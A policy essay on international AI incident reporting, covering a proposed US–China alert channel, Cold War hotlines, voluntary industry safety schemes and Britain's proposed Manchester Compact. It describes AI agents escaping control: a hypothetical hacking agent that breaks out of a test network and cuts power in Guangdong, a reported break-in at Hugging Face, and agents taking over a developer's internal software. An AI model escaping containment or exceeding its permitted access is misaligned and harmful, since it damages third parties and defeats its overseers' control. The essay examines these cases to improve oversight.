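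Trump can support the channel without contradicting himself, because it is an arrangement between two governments, not a global rule, and it requires no American company to change anything. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, and may see the channel as a first step towards them. The two leaders can therefore agree to build it while disagreeing about what it should lead to. Their disagreement would matter more if the dialogue moved from warnings to common safety requirements.

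In an interview the next day, Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview, he said the agreement covered any "major military operation". The second version is much narrower, because it would leave out a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks can tell which version Xi accepted. Xi and President Biden had made a more limited statement in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

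### Earlier lines, answered and unanswered

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was originally a pair of teleprinter circuits. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach the White House in full, so in 1963 the two governments installed a direct text link. Written messages gave translators exact words to work from and leaders time to think. Operators at both ends sent test messages around the clock, so each side knew the line worked and was staffed.

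The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, and Soviet commanders could watch the aircraft to check whether this was true. Leaders could also use the link to lie. In December 1979, two days after Soviet troops killed Afghanistan's leader, Leonid Brezhnev used it to tell President Carter that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

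American experience with China has been worse. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan and made an emergency landing there. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In 2008 the two defence ministries set up a dedicated telephone link. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese ministry refused. It said a few days later that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

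The second refusal is more worrying for the AI channel because the equipment existed and the silence was deliberate. American officials want a crisis line most when relations are worst, but Chinese officials have at times refused to talk until relations improved. Both governments seem to recognise the problem. Alongside the AI channel, their militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua.

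The closest precedent in subject matter is a cyber channel between the United States and Russia. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which already exchanged arms-control notices around the clock, for questions about cyber incidents. They also added a telephone line between senior officials and an exchange of technical information between their cyber-response teams. On 31 October 2016, a week before the presidential election, the Obama administration sent a warning about Russian hacking through the centres. Russia received the warning but continued to deny that it had interfered. That message was an accusation, whereas governments would use the AI channel mainly for admissions, which are harder to obtain.

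The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of cyber contact points in May 2024, and more than 100 states have since joined. Each names a diplomat, a technical contact or both, and UN staff send test messages to see who replies. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, points out that concrete tasks such as naming a contact are easy to monitor. She also finds that states find these measures easier to write than to carry out, because negotiators look for wording everyone can accept and leave the details for later. The American and Chinese governments have so far done the same.

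These cases suggest that the AI channel needs people on duty at all hours, written messages, frequent tests and engineers who can talk to each other without waiting for ministers. It would also be safer outside the trade talks, where it began. The first AI dialogue took place under the trade mechanism, and Bessent's main business with China is economic. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If trade officials also run the incident channel, an argument over tariffs could close it.

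### An alert about a power failure

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a Saturday night. The agent escapes through a badly configured network and reaches the control computers of a power company in Guangdong, in southern China. Operators can no longer monitor part of their grid, and 40,000 homes lose power. Within an hour, the power company's engineers find logins from American IP addresses. Staff at the AI company notice the unusual traffic after four hours and call a government contact.

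A useful first message from Washington would be short:

- who is sending it, at what time, and how to reach them;
- which computers the agent is thought to have entered, and when;
- that no American agency ordered the action, and the basis for saying so;
- whether the agent is still running, with the network addresses and stolen passwords it used, so that the engineers can lock it out;
- what the Americans do not yet know, and when they will write again.

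An explanation of why the agent did this can come later, because the power is already out and finding the cause might take weeks, as it did for OpenAI and METR after the Hugging Face break-in.

American officials would have several reasons to hesitate. The message would be an admission, and the Chinese government could publish it or use it to demand compensation. If American intelligence agencies had seen the intrusion before the company did, a precise account could reveal which Chinese networks they watch. The company's first report might be wrong, and if the government blamed an American agent for somebody else's attack, it would have trouble retracting the claim. The company's lawyers may also want to review every sentence.

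A Chinese official would have to consider that the message was cover for a deliberate attack, or for a test of how China responds to one. The list of addresses might be a trick to make engineers change their settings during an emergency. A rival could learn how much damage the intrusion had done even from a polite acknowledgement. Pleil describes how hackers plant foreign-language text or use someone else's servers to mislead investigators, so the American addresses would be weak evidence either way.

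Silence is harder to interpret than a message. Suppose Chinese officials start with a 20% suspicion that the American government ordered the attack, and six hours pass without a message. If the government did order it, the chance of silence is perhaps 95%. If it didn't, it can send a message only once it knows about the accident. Suppose the company finds the problem, tells the government and gets a message sent within six hours only 30% of the time. The chance of silence after an accident is then 70%, so the officials' suspicion rises only to about 25%.

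Suppose American monitoring and reporting were good enough that a warning followed 90% of accidents within six hours. Silence after an accident would then be rare, so six hours without a warning would raise the suspicion of an attack to about 70%. Better reporting therefore makes any remaining delay more dangerous. The remedy is a holding message such as "We have seen reports of a power failure in Guangdong and are checking." Even if an attacker were just as likely to send that message, the suspicion would stay at 20% instead of rising to 70%.

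The same arithmetic shows that an alert is more convincing when it comes with a working means of stopping the agent. The table still assumes the slower reporting system. Suppose that after an accident, Washington is silent 70% of the time, sends a statement alone 6% of the time, and sends a statement with a working means of stopping the agent 24% of the time. After a deliberate attack, the assumed figures are 95%, 4% and 1%. The last figure is so low because handing over the means of stopping the agent would defeat the purpose of the attack.

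| What arrives within six hours | Suspicion if it began at 20% | Suspicion if it began at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25% | 67% |
| a bare statement that it was an accident | 14% | 50% |
| the same statement, with the means to stop the agent | 1% | 6% |

If the roles were reversed, the position of American officials would be closer to the last column. Since 2024 American agencies have publicly accused Chinese state hackers of placing themselves in American power and water networks to prepare for a conflict, which the Chinese government denies. American officials would therefore be sceptical of a Chinese assurance that an agent had strayed into an American power company, and a bare statement would leave them at even odds on whether it was true. The addresses and passwords would be far more persuasive because the officials could check them for themselves, as the Soviet side could with Johnson's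 aircraft in 1967.

The channel should also let the affected country ask first, because the victim may learn of an incident before the government that would send the alert. In the invented case, the power company's engineers know about the intrusion three hours before the AI company does, and in the Hugging Face case, the victim published its account before OpenAI had made the connection. Bessent has described only alerts that a government sends about its own country's models. The two governments could also agree on a right to ask "Is this yours?" and receive a reply within a few hours, even if the reply is "We don't know yet". This would also make a refusal to answer easier to recognise.

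### What the channel is worth

Supporters mostly see the channel as a precaution that requires no concessions from either country. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy does.

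That is a weakness if the aim is restraint, but it helps explain why the agreement was possible. The two-developer game had a good outcome only if both players preferred mutual restraint to winning alone, and Bessent's remarks suggest that his government may not have that preference. An incident channel can work without it. American and Soviet leaders still wanted to avoid an accidental war while they kept adding warheads for two decades after 1963.

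Doubters focus more on whether anyone would use the channel honestly. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold it back. Both views, reported by EconoTimes, are compatible with having a channel, and the gaps LaRoche identifies are fairly good topics to negotiate next.

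The dispute over technology exports is harder to settle through negotiation. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the summit, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. China has proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its own export control list, partly on the grounds that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). An official in either country who reports that a model has escaped therefore gives the other government an argument for tighter export controls.

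How much this incentive matters depends on what the other side can already see. After a blackout, the victim knows that something has happened, so the sender can only choose whether to explain it, and a frank message may prevent retaliation. If an agent escapes inside a company and does no damage abroad, the other government knows nothing and the sender gains little by telling it. The channel is therefore least likely to carry reports of these near misses, although they would show how careful a country's developers are.

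Even a candid government can pass on only what its companies have told it. If the Medicare website had been Chinese, even the best hotline would have had nothing to transmit for most of the summer, because the company had not yet told its government about the incident.

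## What the cases share and where they differ

The tables below set the three precedents beside the five AI cases.

| Case | Who reports | To whom | What triggers a report | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons returns | governments | other members, and the public if the government allows it | a yearly date, 15 April | nobody has the job |
| Aviation near misses | pilots, controllers and other staff | NASA | a mistake or a hazard | NASA can phone the sender; the FAA can investigate separately |
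| Nuclear accidents | the government of the country concerned | the IAEA and affected countries | a release that may matter across a border | neighbours with radiation monitors |
| Company safety reports | AI developers | mostly the public | a new model or a set date | nobody, or an auditor the company hires |
| Joint model tests | government institutes and rival developers | one another, then the public | an agreement to test | anyone with the same tasks and model |
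| Singapore's proposed pilot | governments, drawing on AI users | other participating governments | a failure or near miss | undecided |
| The 2026 break-ins | AI developers | the system's owner, governments, the public | the developer's own discovery | the owner, if it has records; outsiders the developer invites |
| The US–China channel | the two governments | each other | a "serious" incident, not yet defined | the country whose systems suffered |

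| Case | What protects the reporter | Who stays out | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons returns | the right to keep a return from the public | 35 states had never filed by August 2025 | nothing formal |
| Aviation near misses | anonymity and a waived penalty | in effect, aircraft manufacturers | the full penalty, if the FAA finds out |
| Nuclear accidents | nothing | weapons accidents, which are optional | exposure, if fallout reaches a monitor |
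| Company safety reports | permission to withhold secrets and dangerous details | eight of 20 Seoul signatories had no known framework by December 2025 | criticism, unless a law requires the report |
| Joint model tests | secret tasks, and sometimes unnamed models | China, from the ten-member network | nothing |
| Singapore's proposed pilot | undecided | nobody has publicly joined yet | nothing |
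| The 2026 break-ins | nothing | unknown, since outsiders hear of only some cases | exposure, if the owner or a journalist finds out |
| The US–China channel | secrecy, if both sides keep it | every other country | possibly suspicion of an attack |

In most of these cases, the party with the most to lose decides whether there is anything to report. Joint tests are different because the tester scores the model regardless of the developer's wishes, so exaggerating is riskier for the developer than it would be in a questionnaire.

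But tests cover fewer things than a company can describe. Although they can show that a released model refuses dangerous requests, they can't show whether managers stopped a training run after a warning, so somebody at the company has to describe that. Tests also become outdated, as the British institute found with its hardest hacking simulation, whereas a true description of how a company handles alarms may stay useful for years. Tests and descriptions work best together, with tests chosen to catch a false description. If a company writes that its monitors stop agents from leaving a closed network, an outside tester can try to get an agent out.

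Confidential peer review gives the checker much better access but shows the public nothing. The nuclear operators' argument for secrecy is good, because reviews written for publication tend to be polite. But American nuclear secrecy had a limit. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 the industry's own reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had twice shown its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A manager could be frank with INPO but could not ignore it indefinitely. An auditor under the White House Accord has no regulator to turn to if the company's board does nothing.

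A regulator's promise of leniency is valuable because the regulator has the power to punish, as in aviation. AI developers mostly face the threat of punishment without a promise of leniency, as OpenAI did when California sued it.

Outsiders who can detect a failure do part of a regulator's work, as Sweden did in 1986 and Hugging Face did in 2026. But an AI scheme that relies on victims and journalists will keep missing failures that only the developer sees, such as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software. Those failures are also the most useful warnings, and finding them requires people inside the company who have the right to look for them.

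### Three kinds of trust

States have to trust other states, and governments have to trust companies. The public has to decide whether to believe a company and whether to believe the government that says it has checked the company's claims.

A measure that helps one of these relationships can damage another. Nuclear operators are frank with one another because their exchanges are secret, but that secrecy also prevents the public from seeing what they report. Governments can file fuller biological weapons returns if only other governments read them, but then outside scientists cannot compare the returns with published research. Keeping test questions secret can give an AI institute's own government confidence in a result but lead a foreign government to suspect bias.

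The channel between Washington and Beijing could create a conflict of this kind too. An American company that expects its report of an escaped agent to reach Beijing within hours may consult its lawyers before telling the government. Better trust between the two states could therefore make American companies less candid with their own government, unless the government promises them in advance what it will and won't pass on.

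Customers and voters have a right to know which developer's agents broke into a public health website. But if they judge developers by the number of incidents each one discloses, publicity rewards the developer that does the least to find its own failures.

### What civil society added

Outside groups have done much of the work that the official schemes left undone. The BioWeapons Prevention Project read the public returns, Wang and colleagues scored companies on their promises to the White House, METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents, and the editors of the AI Incident Database keep a public record of failures.

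Researchers could test whether a voluntary scheme changed the American chemical industry because the law required every sizeable plant to report its toxic emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. That is currently true of AI, where Wang and colleagues had only what the companies chose to publish and METR needed an invitation. Requiring every large developer to report a few figures, such as hours of outside testing before release or the number of control incidents, would probably help independent scrutiny more than more voluntary promises would.

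Civil society has had less say in writing the rules. At the G7 summit in 2026, AI executives proposed a common framework in which companies and governments would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce them. Civil society's help matters because people who have read and scored company reports know which vague phrases make a promise impossible to check.

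### Responsible Care

The best-studied voluntary safety programme comes from the chemical industry. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian industry's association, warned that companies would "all be tarred by the same brush" (quoted in Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that people considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

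The American version of Responsible Care began in October 1989. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

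King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company or plant only with itself over time, so the safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement. They warn that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

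Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that looked only at its own members could have called the programme a success. Its successor, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures of this sort. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) lists a 45% fall in sulphur oxides since 2017, using data from members alone. The US government's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals, led to the same dispute. One study credited it with large reductions, and another found that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time (Innes and Sam, 2008, recount both). AI companies' reports on their own progress deserve the same caution.

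Later work on Responsible Care gave mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Over the same years, however, membership seems to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If the same holds for AI, developers will take voluntary precautions against the theft of their models more readily than against harm to other people.

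The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions either. A large effect would probably have shown up, but these results don't rule out a smaller one. They are the most awkward findings for anyone who hopes that auditors will fix the AI schemes.

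One likely reason is that the original codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. A certifier who confirms that the procedures exist can pass a plant whose emissions have not fallen. The two-developer game assumed a check that careless developers usually fail, but they may often pass a check on paperwork. Auditors under the White House Accord will assess a company's safety controls, and they would learn much more by attacking the controls than by reading about them.

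King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which Joseph Rees considered very successful after studying both programmes. INPO had fewer members, less competition among them, and a regulator behind it that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, but they compete more like chemical companies, or even harder.

### Do voluntary schemes lead to law or delay it?

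People who see voluntary schemes as a path to law can point to California, which made the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks compulsory for the largest American signatories. The promise gave legislators a model that leading companies had already accepted. Similarly, the weak Helsinki measures of 1975 led to compulsory inspections in 1986, and the IAEA's members had voluntary guidelines to build on when Chernobyl made them want a treaty.

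Companies that already keep a promise may also come to favour a law, because it would impose the same costs on rivals that haven't kept it. The White House is considering giving its Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The opposing view is that a voluntary promise relieves the pressure that would otherwise produce a law. King and Lenox describe membership of a scheme like Responsible Care as a form of insurance. After an accident, a company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the White House's terms for AI companies as "police yourselves". Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law even though members of parliament want stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain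 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The biological weapons returns are not a clear case of delay, even though they have gone on for almost 40 years without verification. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001 for other reasons, and nothing suggests that it would have accepted inspections if the returns had not existed.

The two sides disagree about how much a voluntary scheme lowers the chance of a law, and a rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a law would prevent 20 units of harm and has a 50% chance of passing, so that it prevents 10 units on average. A voluntary scheme prevents 4 units as long as there is no law. If the scheme cuts the chance of a law to 20%, the average harm prevented is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 units, and the public is worse off. If the chance falls only to 45%, the average is 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 4 = 11.2 units, and the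 public is better off. The public does worst when the scheme is weak and politicians treat it as a solution. With these figures, the scheme is worth having as long as the chance of a law stays above 37.5%.

The threat of a law also affects how good a voluntary scheme is. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the prospect of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes. A government that rules out regulation can no longer make that threat. In September 2026 the United States did something similar internationally when it pressed the other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*).

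On balance, the AI record so far supports the first view for publication but is much less encouraging for incident reporting. Several companies had published frameworks before California required them. Hardly any companies routinely reported what agents did internally, and the state's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. A few years of voluntary near-miss reports might have shown legislators which incidents their definition missed. That is a reason to start a voluntary scheme now, with a fixed date for deciding whether to make it compulsory.

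### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026 and wants the G20 to adopt it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

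Burnham acted after a warning from AISI, the British testing institute. In a letter, AISI said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

| Question | What Britain has proposed | What the announcement leaves open |
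|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | developers | which ones |
| To whom? | governments and the public | who gets which details |
| What triggers a report? | known risks, and incidents | definitions, and a deadline firmer than "quick" |
| Who can check? | independent experts | who appoints them, and what they may see |
| What protects the reporter? | nothing yet | whether a report can serve as evidence in court |
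| What follows from silence? | nothing yet | any penalty or right to ask questions |

The Compact covers more than any of the AI schemes in the first two tables, because it combines disclosure by developers with outside checks and would apply across borders. Most of its details have yet to be worked out. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, which should show whether the British government intends a questionnaire or something closer to an inspection.

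Britain has proposed more exact rules at home. A bill before parliament would make providers of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and would raise the fines for those that break the rules. The Compact as announced sets no matching deadline for an AI developer whose agent causes such an attack.

AISI is the obvious candidate to do the checking. It has staff who can build hard tests, and Burnham has offered its help to AI companies and other governments. But *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Developers may share less with AISI if its findings could be used against them. China might also object because AISI tests Chinese models jointly with the American government, and would probably want its own experts to take part in the tests or repeat them.

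The agreement depends most on the United States, whose government has the power to make most of the leading developers open their records, and then on China, which can do the same for the rest. Both countries, along with Britain, backed an American statement in September that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). An agreement that relied on existing institutes could be compatible with that statement, but setting up an international inspectorate would conflict with it.

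China's position is harder to predict. Days before it backed the statement, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports. In July China had founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined at the signing in Shanghai, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China may prefer to discuss standards there. India looks like a more natural ally. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at the previous G20 summit and wanted systems that affect people's lives to be "auditable", the Deccan Herald reported.

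If the two leading AI powers refuse, Britain could go ahead with a "coalition of the willing", a phrase from the headline of Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Like Singapore's pilot, the group would consist mostly of countries that buy frontier models. It could not send anyone into a developer's offices in California or Hangzhou, but its members could agree to buy AI for their ministries and hospitals only from developers that report incidents by a fixed deadline and admit outside testers. Together, they might be too large a market for developers to ignore.
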